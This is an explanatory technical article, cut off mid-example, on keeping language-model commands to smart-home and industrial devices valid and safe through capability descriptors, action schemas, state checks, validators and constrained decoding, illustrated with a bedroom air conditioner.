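# Keeping language-model commands to physical devices executable and safe with capability descriptors, action schemas and state checks

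## From a spoken request to a device command

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now operate physical equipment, including air conditioners, door locks, ovens, robots, and the heating and ventilation of whole buildings. A person says or types a request in ordinary words, the model turns it into a short structured instruction, or command, and other software passes the command to the machine. Sometimes the machine cannot carry out the command, or carries it out with bad results. Engineers therefore add safeguards: a description of what each device can do, a fixed format for the model's output, a record of current settings, checks before a command leaves the system, and limits inside the machine.

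A command is *executable* when the device it names can carry it out in its current state, and *safe* when its physical effect does no harm in the circumstances. An oven can heat to 250 °C whether or not anyone is at home, so the command is executable either way, but it can be unsafe when the house is empty.

Before voice assistants for household devices used large language models, they matched each utterance to one of a fixed list of intents and then filled in a few blanks, or slots. The system in *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) converted speech to text, picked an intent such as SwitchLightOn, and extracted the room. *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) treats the French command "Allume la lumière" (turn on the light) similarly, with one slot for the action and one for the device. Such templates keep a system close to what its designers programmed but handle unexpected wording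 poorly, as Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*. Researchers then added large language models, at first to answer set questions inside a fixed program. In *SAGE*, Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) built an agent, a program in which the language model itself chooses each next step, such as reading a device's documentation, looking up its state, or sending it a command. The agent completed 75% of 50 test tasks, against 30% for earlier designs that also used language models. Commercial assistants of the time, such as Alexa, still relied on explicit and highly structured phrases.

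### Why the output is uncertain

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of others. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The result depends only on the model's training and the text so far, which begins with the instructions and information that a developer or user supplies (the prompt).

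The model generates commands by the same process. Where the format requires a number of degrees, "24" might have a probability of 96% and "25" a probability of 2%. Small uncertainties add up over a whole command. If each of twenty tokens had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all twenty would be right only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power 20). This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real tokens are not independent and a closing bracket is far more predictable than a device name.

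Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the sampling temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that some variation remains even then, and the measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) show random shifts in the token probabilities themselves on several types of processor. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since a model that gives the wrong device 60% of the probability will name that device every time at temperature zero.

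A chatbot's user can read a mistake of this kind and doubt it, but a device command usually goes unread to a machine that does what it specifies. Jin and colleagues call the difference between the random generator and the deterministic device a "reliability gap". *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model control in buildings, likewise notes that an invalid output can become a wrong action rather than just a wrong answer. How much this matters depends on the device. A lamp that comes on by mistake is easy to correct, but *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) gives the more serious examples of an oven that keeps running with nobody there and a front door that opens to anyone at night.

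### A bedroom air conditioner

Consider an air conditioner in a bedroom. It has four modes (cool, heat, dry and fan-only), a setpoint, meaning the target temperature, of 16 to 30 °C in whole degrees, and five fan speeds. Its capability descriptor, the machine-readable record of what it can do, might look like this in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields:

```json
{
  "device": "bedroom_ac",
  "actions": {
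    "turn_on": {},
    "turn_off": {},
    "set": {
      "mode": ["cool", "heat", "dry", "fan_only"],
      "setpoint_c": {"min": 16, "max": 30, "step": 1},
      "fan_speed": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
    }
  }
}
```

The descriptor stays the same from day to day. A state snapshot records the settings and sensor readings at one moment:

```json
{
  "device": "bedroom_ac",
  "time": "22:10",
  "power": "on",
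  "mode": "fan_only",
  "fan_speed": 2,
  "room_temp_c": 28
}
```

Someone now says, "Cool the bedroom to 24 degrees." A correct command is:

```json
{
  "device": "bedroom_ac",
  "action": "set",
  "parameters": {"mode": "cool", "setpoint_c": 24}
}
```

Any setting that a "set" command leaves out stays as it was, so the fan continues at speed 2.

The example is slightly simpler than most real units. Daikin's *Room Air Conditioner Operation Manual* (2022) covers models with the same four modes plus an automatic one, and with five numbered airflow rates plus automatic and quiet settings. Users set the temperature in half-degree steps, from 18 to 32 °C for cooling and from 10 to 30 °C for heating. They cannot change the temperature in dry or fan-only mode, or the airflow in dry mode. The bedroom unit has the same two restrictions, but its descriptor omits them because it lists each setting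 separately.

Software often keeps the descriptor and the snapshot in one record. Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, does this for heating and cooling equipment. Its developer page, *Climate entity*, defines `hvac_modes` as the modes a device offers and `hvac_mode` as its current mode. The first belongs to the descriptor, along with `min_temp`, `max_temp` and `target_temperature_step`, and the second belongs to the snapshot, along with `current_temperature`.

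Formally, a command is a triple (*d*, *a*, *p*) of a device, an action and parameter values. Wu and colleagues also require *a* to be an action that *d* supports. Other notations contain the same information. Jin and colleagues list the room as a fourth item, which an identifier such as `bedroom_ac` already includes, and *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes, writes a command as a device, a service and its arguments.

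### The path of the request

If the person speaks, speech recognition turns the sound into text. An error at this step can go undetected by later checks. For example, if the recogniser outputs "twenty" when the person said "twenty-eight", a range check will not detect the mistake because both numbers are within the unit's range.

The system then collects the state. In Wu and colleagues' design, an Aggregator program queries all the devices in parallel and merges the answers into one snapshot, and a fault in one device does not stop the rest. Another program builds the prompt from the request, the snapshot and the descriptors. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) shows a typical prompt, which lists the methods the model may use and each room's devices with their current values and permitted ranges (a bedroom light at brightness 65, range 0 to 100). The prompt also instructs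 the model to output `error_input` for any device or attribute that does not exist.

Next, the model generates output that must follow the action schema, a fixed format that defines field names, types and allowed values. A developer can request this format in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break it. Wu and colleagues divide the output into a message for the user, a field marking whether the request needs clarification, and a list of commands. Only the list can reach a device, so text in the message cannot be executed as a command.

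At this point the command is still only text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual exchange. The application sends the model a request and a list of functions, the model returns a function name with arguments, and the application runs the corresponding code. The result goes back to the model, which writes a reply or makes another call. Because only the application executes functions, there is always ordinary software between the model's output and the machine. A validator belongs in this software, as deterministic code that accepts or refuses each command.

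If the validator accepts the command, a dispatcher sends it to the air conditioner, which changes its mode and setpoint and returns its new state. If the validator rejects the command, the device should stay as it was and the system should receive the reason. The simulator in *SMH-Bench*, for example, checks that the device supports the operation and that each parameter has a permitted type and value, and it rejects an invalid command without changing the state of the home. Either way, it returns the outcome to the model, which can then try again or ask the user.

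### Four questions about a command

A designer can put four questions to any command, and each draws on information that the one before it did not need.

| Question | What a check needs | Parameters that fail for the bedroom unit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | the action schema | `"setpoint_c": "a bit cooler"` |
| Does the device support it? | the descriptor | `"setpoint_c": 35` |
| Does it make sense in the present state? | the snapshot | `"setpoint_c": 24` alone, with the unit in fan-only mode |
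| Is it safe? | the people and surroundings | `"mode": "heat", "setpoint_c": 30`, with an infant asleep in a hot room |

A command is executable when the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. Masood and colleagues show how small models fail the simplest of these checks. They described a home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock to three versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Asked to set the balcony light to 150%, the 3-billion version put a colon where the syntax required a full stop. The 1.5-billion version used correct syntax but included the impossible value 150. The largest version set the light to 100%, which the lamp supports but the user had not requested; it should have refused. These are small and fairly old models, and larger ones do much better, but the best of 13 models in *SMH-Bench* still failed on 4.7% of simple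 control requests.

It is harder to tell from a command alone whether it makes sense in the device's current state. Setting the bedroom unit to 24 °C is right if it is already cooling but pointless if it is only running its fan, though its capability descriptor is the same in both cases. If the unit silently ignored the setting, the room would stay at 28 °C while the assistant reported success. Including the current state in the prompt helps, but the model may still produce a command that conflicts with it. In *An Autonomous Agent Framework for Feature-Label Extraction from Device Dialogues*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave their air-conditioner model a descriptor with the unit's location, functions and current state, which they described as "guaranteeing that every decision is executable". Yet their scoring rules check that the output does not set a temperature in fan-only mode, which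 would be unnecessary if the guarantee held. The state in the prompt can also be out of date by the time the command reaches the device.

Safety depends on facts that may not appear in any of these records. Daikin warns that air that is too warm or too cool can harm health, and it warns against running the unit near flammable gas because of the risk of fire or explosion. The bedroom unit's descriptor and snapshot contain no information about an infant or a gas leak, so even `turn_on` would be executable when gas in the room makes it dangerous.

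Conversely, a command that the device cannot carry out can still lead to harm. Masood and colleagues also gave the three Qwen models the request "good night, secure the front door". Two of them wrote calls that did not exist in that home, and the third put a needless unlock command before the correct lock command. A strict validator would correctly reject the two nonexistent calls, but the door would stay as it was, perhaps unlocked all night if nobody was told of the rejection.

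Answering all four questions does not establish whether the command is what the person meant. In the same home, "turn off the light" could refer to either of two lights, and all three models turned off the one in the living room. Asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that the home did not have, two of them set the living-room thermostat to a valid temperature instead. Masood and colleagues' own system, Trail, chooses only among operations that the home supports, and it correctly refused both requests. But when the room was at 21 °C and the request was to make it "a bit warmer", Trail set the thermostat to 26 °C, while the reference answer was 22 °C.

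## How a device describes what it can do

The earlier capability descriptor for the bedroom air conditioner used a made-up format. Real devices use formats that an industry body or a platform company has published, so that one controller can operate equipment from many manufacturers. Matter is a smart-home standard from an industry group, the Connectivity Standards Alliance. Samsung's SmartThings platform has its own format, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a more general one, the Thing Description, for any device that a program can reach over a network. All three list values to read and actions to perform, but they differ in how precisely a manufacturer can state a limit.

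### Matter

Matter groups a device's functions into *clusters*, such as one for locking a door and another for running a thermostat. Each cluster contains commands, events and attributes, which are values that a controller can read and sometimes write. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Data Model and device types* uses the door-lock cluster as an example. `LockType` is a constant attribute that gives the category of lock, while `LockState` shows whether the door is currently locked. `LockDoor` and `UnlockDoor` are commands, and `DoorLockAlarm` is an event that records problems such as a jammed lock. Although `LockType` and `LockState` are attributes of the same cluster, the first belongs in a descriptor and the second in a state snapshot.

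A *device type* sets the minimum set of clusters that a kind of product must support. Under the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025), for example, a dimmable plug must have the on/off and level-control clusters, with levels from 1 to 254, but the manufacturer can leave out occupancy sensing. The standard is large, and Project CHIP's list for developers, *Matter Clusters Implementation Status (159 total)*, includes 159 clusters.

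A cluster's *feature map* is a number in which each binary digit shows whether a device has a particular optional feature. In the Connectivity Standards Alliance's machine-readable file for the thermostat cluster, heating is worth 1, cooling 2, and automatic switching between them 32. The bedroom unit heats and cools but has no automatic mode, so its feature map is 1 + 2 = 3.

With JSON in place of Matter's binary encoding, the main part of the unit's record would look like this:

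```json
{
  "Thermostat": {
    "FeatureMap": 3,
    "ControlSequenceOfOperation": 4,
    "AbsMinCoolSetpointLimit": 1600,
    "AbsMaxCoolSetpointLimit": 3000,
    "AbsMinHeatSetpointLimit": 1600,
    "AbsMaxHeatSetpointLimit": 3000,
    "SystemMode": 7
  },
  "FanControl": {"SpeedMax": 5, "SpeedSetting": 2}
}
```

Matter gives temperatures in hundredths of a degree, so 1600 means 16 °C. A `ControlSequenceOfOperation` value of 4 means that the unit can both heat and cool, and a `SystemMode` value of 7 means fan-only. Matter has separate setpoints for heating and cooling, so software that translates "24 degrees" into a Matter command first needs to establish whether the person wants heating or cooling.

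The setpoint is mandatory but the four temperature limits are optional, according to Matter.js, an open-source implementation whose code reproduces the standard's wording. A device must answer a setpoint outside its limits with the code `CONSTRAINT_ERROR`, and for a controller without the published range, this error may be the only indication of a limit. The cluster also has no field for step size, so it doesn't show whether a unit accepts half degrees or only whole degrees.

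The feature map covers only some of the modes. Heating, cooling and automatic operation each have a binary digit, but the optional fan-only and dry modes do not. A feature map of 3 therefore fits both the bedroom unit and a unit that can only heat and cool.

Matter links some settings to each other. On a thermostat with an automatic mode, the heating and cooling setpoints must stay a minimum distance apart. Suppose that distance is 2.5 °C, with heating at 20 °C and cooling at 24 °C. If a controller raises the heating setpoint to 23 °C, the thermostat must move the cooling setpoint to 25.5 °C, even though the controller did not request that change. However, the rules for writing a cooling setpoint cover only the limits and the heating setpoint, not the current mode. A unit in fan-only mode is therefore not required to refuse a setpoint of 24 °C, and can store it and report success.

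The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes "Thermostat Suggestions", a feature introduced in the June 2026 version of the standard. A controller sends a time-limited recommendation tied to one of the thermostat's presets, and the thermostat checks it against the user's preferences and recent changes. If someone has just adjusted the temperature by hand, the thermostat can decline a suggestion that arrives moments later and return a standard explanation. Matter 1.6 also gives devices a standard way to report their capabilities and operating limits. Manufacturers will adopt both features on their own timetables, so controllers will encounter older devices without them for years.

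### SmartThings and the Thing Description

In SmartThings, a *capability* is a function with attributes, which hold its state, and commands, which can take arguments. SmartThings defines attribute values in JSON Schema, a common notation for the permitted contents of a JSON record. Its documentation gives the example of a light whose colour temperature is a whole number from 2600 to 9000, in kelvin. The same pattern works for the bedroom unit:

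```json
{
  "setpoint": {
    "schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "value": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30},
        "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["C"], "default": "C"}
      },
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    "required": ["value"]
  },
  "mode": {
    "schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "value": {"type": "string",
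                  "enum": ["cool", "heat", "dry", "fan_only"]}
      },
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    "required": ["value"]
  }
}
```

Here the range and unit are explicit, the type `integer` rules out half degrees, and the list of modes includes the two that Matter's feature map omits. But each attribute has its own schema, and the schema for `setpoint` cannot refer to the value of `mode`, so the schemas cannot express the rule that temperature cannot change in fan-only mode.

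A Thing Description sorts a device's functions into properties, actions and events, and gives the network address for each. Its data fields largely follow JSON Schema, with `minimum`, `maximum`, `unit`, `enum` for a list of permitted values and `multipleOf` for a step. The half-degree steps of the Daikin units would be `"multipleOf": 0.5`. For an action that takes several inputs, a designer can use `oneOf` to list alternative forms, such as a mode with a temperature or a mode alone. This helps with combinations inside one command, but not when a command contains only a setpoint of 24 and leaves out the mode.

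| What the bedroom unit needs to express | Matter thermostat cluster | SmartThings attribute schema | Thing Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, 16 to 30 | yes, but optional | yes | yes |
| Step of 1 degree | no field | yes, through `integer` | yes |
| Unit | fixed by the standard | named in the schema | named in the description |
| Four modes | heat and cool only | yes | yes |
| No temperature change in fan-only mode | no | no | only within a single command |

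### Formal rules between settings

Manufacturing engineers can use a more expressive description called a capability ontology, a formal model of a machine's operations, their inputs and outputs, and the conditions that connect them. In *On the Use of Large Language Models to Generate Capability Ontologies*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues (2024) use one in which a requirement can be constant or depend on another value. For example, a drill has a constant limit on hole diameter, a transport robot can pick up a product only if the product's position equals its own, and a mixing operation needs three volume fractions that add up to 1. An engineer could use the same notation to require that the bedroom unit be in cooling or heating mode before its setpoint changes.

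Writing such a model is laborious and requires a specialist. Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading language models of the time, could do it from plain descriptions. They used seven operations, from adding two numbers to mixing liquids, and included zero, one or three examples in the prompt. They then checked the syntax, ran a program that searches for logical contradictions, and applied a set of constraints that flags missing or invented elements. Even for the complex operations, the ontologies were almost free of errors. However, these checks only examine structure, so they would miss a maximum diameter of 30 where the description had 20. Somebody would have to compare the number with the original.

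### Turning a descriptor into something a model can call

A developer can paste the descriptor into the prompt as text. This is quick, and the text can include any rule, but it can't by itself block a command that breaks one. The usual alternative is a function definition, which gives the model the function's name, a description and a schema for its arguments.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, carries such definitions between programs. An MCP *server* offers a list of functions, or *tools*, and an MCP *client*, such as an assistant, requests the list while running and calls the tools it needs. The developer of the assistant does not have to write code for each device in advance. One tool for the bedroom unit might have this definition:

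```json
{
  "name": "bedroom_ac_set",
  "description": "Change the bedroom air conditioner's settings. The setpoint can change only in cool or heat mode.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "mode": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["cool", "heat", "dry", "fan_only"]},
      "setpoint_c": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30},
      "fan_speed": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5}
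    }
  }
}
```

OpenAI's function definitions contain mostly the same information under slightly different field names. In either format, a program can check a setpoint of 35 against the schema and reject it. The rule about modes is now in the description, where the model can read it but no program enforces it.

The list of tools can also change while the system runs. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that watches a scene and decides when to help. At each moment, every device provides a list of its currently available capabilities, and the assistant may choose only from those. It issues typed function calls, which other software validates before dispatch. A bedroom unit built this way could withdraw its temperature function whenever it was in fan-only mode. Its description would then not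 need to state the rule, but the device's software would have to keep the list up to date.

#### A drill, a robot and four test runs

In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), from the group behind the ontology study, later asked whether MCP could replace ontologies altogether. They represented each capability as an MCP function and described its purpose, units and conditions in plain-language comments. They connected three functions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One looked up a drilling speed for a given material and diameter, another operated a drill on a laboratory production system, and the third sent a mobile robot to carry workpieces between stations.

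The model handled all four test scenarios. In the standard one, it looked up the speed, drilled the hole and sent the robot, in the correct order. When the workpiece started at a different station, it added a transport step first. When the diameter was not in the speed table, it received an error and asked the user for another. When the material was given as "stainless steel" but the table had only "stainless", it received an error, guessed the match and tried again. That guess was harmless, but guessing could lead to the wrong speed if the closest name in the table belonged to a different metal.

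Vieira da Silva and colleagues separate two kinds of limit. A limit on one parameter, such as a diameter of at most 50, can go inside the function as an assertion, a line of code that stops the function if the condition is false. A limit that spans several capabilities, such as a rule that one may run only after another, cannot be checked this way because no single function has the necessary information. They write such limits as text and leave the model to interpret them.

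An assertion gives the same result every time, but a model follows a written rule only with some probability. Suppose a model skips the speed table and guesses 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the diameter and speed are within the drill's range, every assertion passes and the drill starts at the wrong speed for the metal. The four successful runs are weak evidence that this will not happen. A model that broke the ordering rule one time in ten would still complete four runs without a mistake about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

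An engineer can move such a rule back into code by giving a program information about both steps. For example, the speed function could return a record of the material, diameter and speed, and the drill could reject any speed that arrives without a matching record. This takes more work than writing a comment and brings back some of the modelling that the MCP approach was meant to avoid, but it is worthwhile for a rule that protects people or equipment.

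### Reading the documentation on demand

All of these designs need a developer or manufacturer to prepare the list of functions in advance. SAGE, the 2023 agent from Rivkin and colleagues, instead had the model look up what it needed. In a planning step, the model received a list of the home's devices with a short description of each capability, and chose the capabilities that seemed relevant. The agent then retrieved detailed documentation for only those capabilities, from the web if possible and otherwise from the device, and used it to write its request. If the request failed, the agent received the error message and could often correct itself.

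The size of the inventory was one reason for this design. The test home had only eight devices (two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights), but their full state in JSON exceeded GPT-4's 8,000-token limit at the time. To test a simpler single-prompt system, the researchers had to select the relevant parts by hand. Models now accept far longer prompts, and the two in the 2024 ontology study already accepted 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. But a long inventory still adds to the cost of each model call, and Rivkin and colleagues note that models get worse at finding the relevant item as the input grows.

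When a language model works from a device's documentation, nobody has to write code for each new appliance, but the model can still make errors. Of the failures that GPT-4 Turbo repeated in all three runs of a test, 69% came from wrong arguments or badly formed requests. GPT-4 did better, but three of its nine repeated failures used the wrong component of a device, a mistake like confusing a refrigerator's freezer with its main compartment. The devices' own documentation often lacked explanations, so the model had to infer what a function did from its name.

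A fixed list also lets a developer leave out a function that no assistant should use, such as an oven's self-cleaning cycle. SAGE aimed to give the model access to everything a device could do. A system with that aim needs another way to withhold a function.

### When the descriptor is wrong

A validator that relies on a faulty descriptor will repeat its errors, and errors involving units are among the hardest to notice. The *Unify Framework UCL MQTT Reference 1.7.0*, from the chip maker Silicon Labs, contains a schema that requires a thermostat's maximum heating setpoint to be an integer but gives no unit or range. If the thermostat reports a 30 °C maximum as 3000 and the validator reads that number as degrees, the validator will accept a request for 35 °C.

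The Connectivity Standards Alliance's Matter standard defines a pump's level in steps of 0.5%, so level 60 means 30% of the maximum and level 200 means 100%. A model that writes 60 for "60 per cent" produces a valid command that runs the pump at half the intended setting. An "on" command also needs care, because a pump with no stored level goes straight to the highest level allowed.

A descriptor can also list a function that has no physical effect. Matter lets a wall-mounted on/off switch include the level-control cluster so that it behaves consistently in a group with dimmable lights. The switch must accept a command to dim to half and update its recorded level, although the lamp stays at full brightness. An assistant that reads the level back will wrongly register the command as successful. According to the wording in Matter.js, a thermostat that receives an unsupported value for its sensor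 calibration must use the nearest limit and report success, so a controller has to read the value back to find out what was set.

Software updates can make a correct descriptor outdated. Matter devices report version numbers for their software and configuration, which a controller can compare with the ones it last read. According to the standard's text in Matter.js, an update may raise or lower the number of commands a device can process in one message, so a controller should not store that number permanently at installation. Configuration changes are harder to detect in a device that connects to Matter through a *bridge*, which translates from another system, because the standard's text in Matter.js leaves the detection method to the bridge's manufacturer.

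Even the files that define the Matter standard can be inconsistent. *Matter 1.5.1*, a set of notes from the open-source bridge project Matterbridge, lists the thermostat cluster as revision 10 in the specification but revision 9 in the machine-readable file. A developer who generates code from that file could start with the wrong version.

#### The same function, different hazards

A descriptor can be accurate and still omit the fact that matters most for safety. A smart plug offers a model the same "on" and "off" commands whether a lamp or an electric blanket is plugged into it, because Matter's device type describes only the switch, not the load. Turning on the blanket in an empty room could start a fire, whereas turning on the lamp would only waste a little electricity.

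Older devices are even harder to identify. Before version 1.4, manufacturers typically also used the plug-in type for permanently wired dimmers. The Connectivity Standards Alliance gives controllers a rule of thumb based on the device type's revision number, but a device listed only as a dimmable plug at revision 4 or lower could be either plug-in or permanently wired.

The thermostat cluster has the same problem, because Matter uses it for water heaters as well as for rooms. A setpoint of 24 °C is comfortable for a bedroom but far too cool for a shower, while 60 °C is common for stored hot water and can scald anyone who touches it undiluted. A safety rule can use the device type to tell a water heater from an air conditioner. The device type is less informative for a water valve, because Matter does not specify what the valve does when it starts up and lets each manufacturer decide which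 position is the "safe state". The specification also strongly recommends that a valve install updates only while closed, since it might otherwise stay open for a long time by accident.

For these hazards, someone who knows the installation has to record the missing fact, for example that the plug in the spare room powers a blanket. A label such as "bedroom plug 2" is not enough because it doesn't identify the appliance, and the record becomes wrong as soon as somebody moves the plug.

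### Who writes and certifies it

Several parties contribute to the description that a model receives. The Alliance defines Matter's clusters and device types, usually in two releases a year, according to the Matter Handbook. A manufacturer chooses which optional parts to include, enters the values for its product and has the product certified against a particular version of Matter. The device then reports that version. Certification checks that the product conforms to the standard, so a thermostat can pass without publishing its temperature range, which is optional.

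Platforms apply their own rules, which can be loose. Amazon Web Services' *Schema for capability definitions* explains that for shared definitions, the system checks only that each entry is valid JSON Schema. A definition that gives a bedroom air conditioner a maximum of 300 °C would pass.

Usually nobody certifies the final step, in which a developer, or a language model working for one, turns the device's record into a function definition or an MCP tool and decides which limits to keep and which to mention only in the description. If the developer types 36 instead of 30 for the bedroom unit's maximum, the certified device is still correct, but the model and any validator that uses the definition will treat 35 °C as permitted. Generating the definition from the device's record avoids the typing error, provided the record contains the limit.

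## Forcing the model's output into a valid command format

A schema helps only if the model's output follows it. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, choose a model trained on function calls, or use constrained decoding. Many systems combine all three.

### Prompting and function calling

The simplest method is to paste the schema into the prompt, add an example or two and ask for JSON. This works better with larger models and smaller schemas. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on thousands of real schemas with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The output was valid for 90% of the function-call schemas, 65% of schemas with 10 to 30 fields, and only 13% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields. A command for the bedroom air conditioner resembles the function-call group.

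OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* describes a weaker setting called JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not particular fields, so `{"temperature": "warm"}` would pass.

Model developers teach function calling by training the model on many conversations that contain function definitions and correct calls, until a well-formed call is the most probable continuation. The model then typically writes ordinary text until it needs a function, followed by a marker with the function's name and then the arguments in JSON. Training and prompting only change the probabilities of tokens, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, whereas constrained decoding removes invalid tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers add constrained decoding to a function by marking it `strict`. Without that mark, OpenAI guarantees only that the arguments are valid JSON.

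### Constrained decoding, step by step

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, described an efficient form of the method and released it as a software library called Outlines. Their approach starts before the model writes anything, by compiling the required format into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the bedroom unit's setpoint, a whole number from 16 to 30, the automaton is small:

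| Digits so far | Digits allowed next |
|---|---|
| none | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1 | 6 to 9 |
| 2 | 0 to 9 |
| 3 | 0 |

After two digits the number is complete. A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to any depth, so many engines use a context-free grammar for general JSON. This is a richer set of rules, and its parser tracks which brackets are still open.

The model's tokens do not correspond one-to-one with these digits. Its vocabulary might contain "2", "24" and "24}" as single tokens. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this mismatch the chief source of complexity in building such engines. One solution is to run every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from every state and record where it ends up. From the starting state, "24" completes a number and "2" leads to a state from which a number can still be completed, but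 "35" fails because the automaton has no transition for the 5 after the 3. The engine stores the usable tokens for each state in a table.

During generation, the program repeats these steps for each token:

1. It updates the automaton's state to match the text so far, *x*.
2. It looks up *A*, the set of tokens allowed from that state.
3. The model computes a probability *p*(*v* | *x*) for every token *v*.
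4. The program sets the probability of every token outside *A* to zero.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. It samples a token from the result, and stops if that token marks the end.

The new probability *q* of a token is therefore

*q*(*v* | *x*) = *p*(*v* | *x*) / *Z* if *v* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

Engineers call the fourth step masking. Suppose someone asks for 24 °C and the model has just written `"setpoint_c": `. With made-up probabilities, masking has this effect:

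| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `24` | 0.96 | yes | 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98 |
| `25` | 0.02 | yes | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.02 |
| a quotation mark | 0.02 | no | 0 |

The quotation mark would have started a text value such as "24 degrees", which the air conditioner can't use. Masking prevents this but still allows 25, because 25 is as well formed as 24.

If the engine is exact, every completed output follows the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* notes that this doesn't guarantee that generation ends or that the output means the right thing. For example, JSON allows blank space between fields, and OpenAI warns that a model in JSON mode may produce blank space until it reaches the length limit if it isn't instructed to write JSON. A command can also be cut off at that limit, so the application should check why generation stopped before it uses the output.

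### Which limits the format can enforce

A schema, like the earlier ones for the bedroom unit, can make a field mandatory and set its type, allowed values and range. Rules that connect the temperature to the mode need conditional schemas, which are covered later. An engine may not enforce everything in a schema, and providers differ mainly in how they handle numeric ranges. The relevant documentation is OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Google Cloud's *Structured output*, AWS's pages on Bedrock, and the pages from dottxt, the company behind Outlines.

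| Service | List of allowed values | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes, except on fine-tuned models |
| Anthropic | yes, apart from capital letters | no |
| AWS Bedrock | yes | no |
| Google, Gemini API | yes | yes |
| Google Cloud | text values only | yes |
| dottxt | yes | yes |

Anthropic's service returns an error if a schema contains `maximum`. Most of the company's helper libraries avoid this by moving the limit from the schema into the field's text description. Many then check the finished output against the original schema, but one TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas does not. A developer who used that helper for the bedroom unit could set a maximum of 30 and get no error, but nothing would block a value of 35. Google Cloud's service carries a similar risk because it ignores unsupported schema fields.

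If a provider does not enforce numeric ranges, a developer can list the permitted numbers instead. The bedroom unit has only 15 possible setpoints, and the Daikin units' heating range of 10 to 30 °C in half-degree steps has 41. Anthropic and AWS accept lists of numbers, but on Google Cloud the developer would have to write the numbers as text and convert them afterwards.

OpenAI also requires every field to be present, so a command that changes only the fan speed needs `null` for the setpoint, and the dispatcher must read `null` as "leave unchanged". Anthropic allows at most 20 strict functions in one request, fewer than a home with one function per device might need. It advises developers to reserve them for functions where a violation would cause real problems, in a home probably the oven and the front-door lock before the lamps.

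Engines that developers run themselves also differ in how well they enforce a schema. Geng and colleagues tested four of them on an official collection of JSON Schema cases in 45 categories, where an engine had to allow every valid example and block every invalid one. XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, Outlines in 8, llama.cpp in 7 and Guidance in 1. Outlines rejected at least one schema outright in 42 categories, llama.cpp in 37 and XGrammar in 3. For a physical device, rejecting a schema is better than letting invalid output through, because the developer learns at once that the limit will not work. These results date from January 2025 and the engines have changed since, so a developer should check that the current version blocks a setpoint of 35.

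### When the request has no valid answer

Suppose someone says, "Heat the bedroom to 35 degrees." The unit stops at 30, and a strict engine enforces that limit. At the setpoint, the model might give these probabilities:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `35` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `30` | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| `25` | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| a quotation mark | 0.01 | 0 |

The program must choose an allowed token, so it sends 30 about two times in three and 25 the rest of the time. Both commands are well formed and within range. The result is no better if the model's vocabulary splits numbers into single digits. The model writes "3", which is allowed because 30 is valid, and can then only add "0".

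A range check after this step can't catch the request for 35 °C, because the output no longer contains that number. Without masking, the model would probably have written 35, the validator would have rejected it, and the assistant could have told the user about the limit. With masking, the room heats to 30 °C and the assistant may report success. The user is never asked whether 30 is close enough or whether the speech recogniser misheard "twenty-five". Device names cause the same problem. If `bedroom_ac` is the only air conditioner on the list, a request for one in the kitchen can only produce `bedroom_ac`.

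OpenAI warns that the model always tries to fit its answer to the schema and may invent content when the input does not suit it. The schema therefore needs a valid way to refuse or to ask. JSON Schema's `anyOf` keyword, which accepts any one of several forms, can provide it. Google's *Structured outputs* uses `anyOf` in a spam filter whose output has one set of fields for spam and another for everything else. A schema for the bedroom unit's temperature commands could follow the same pattern:

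```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
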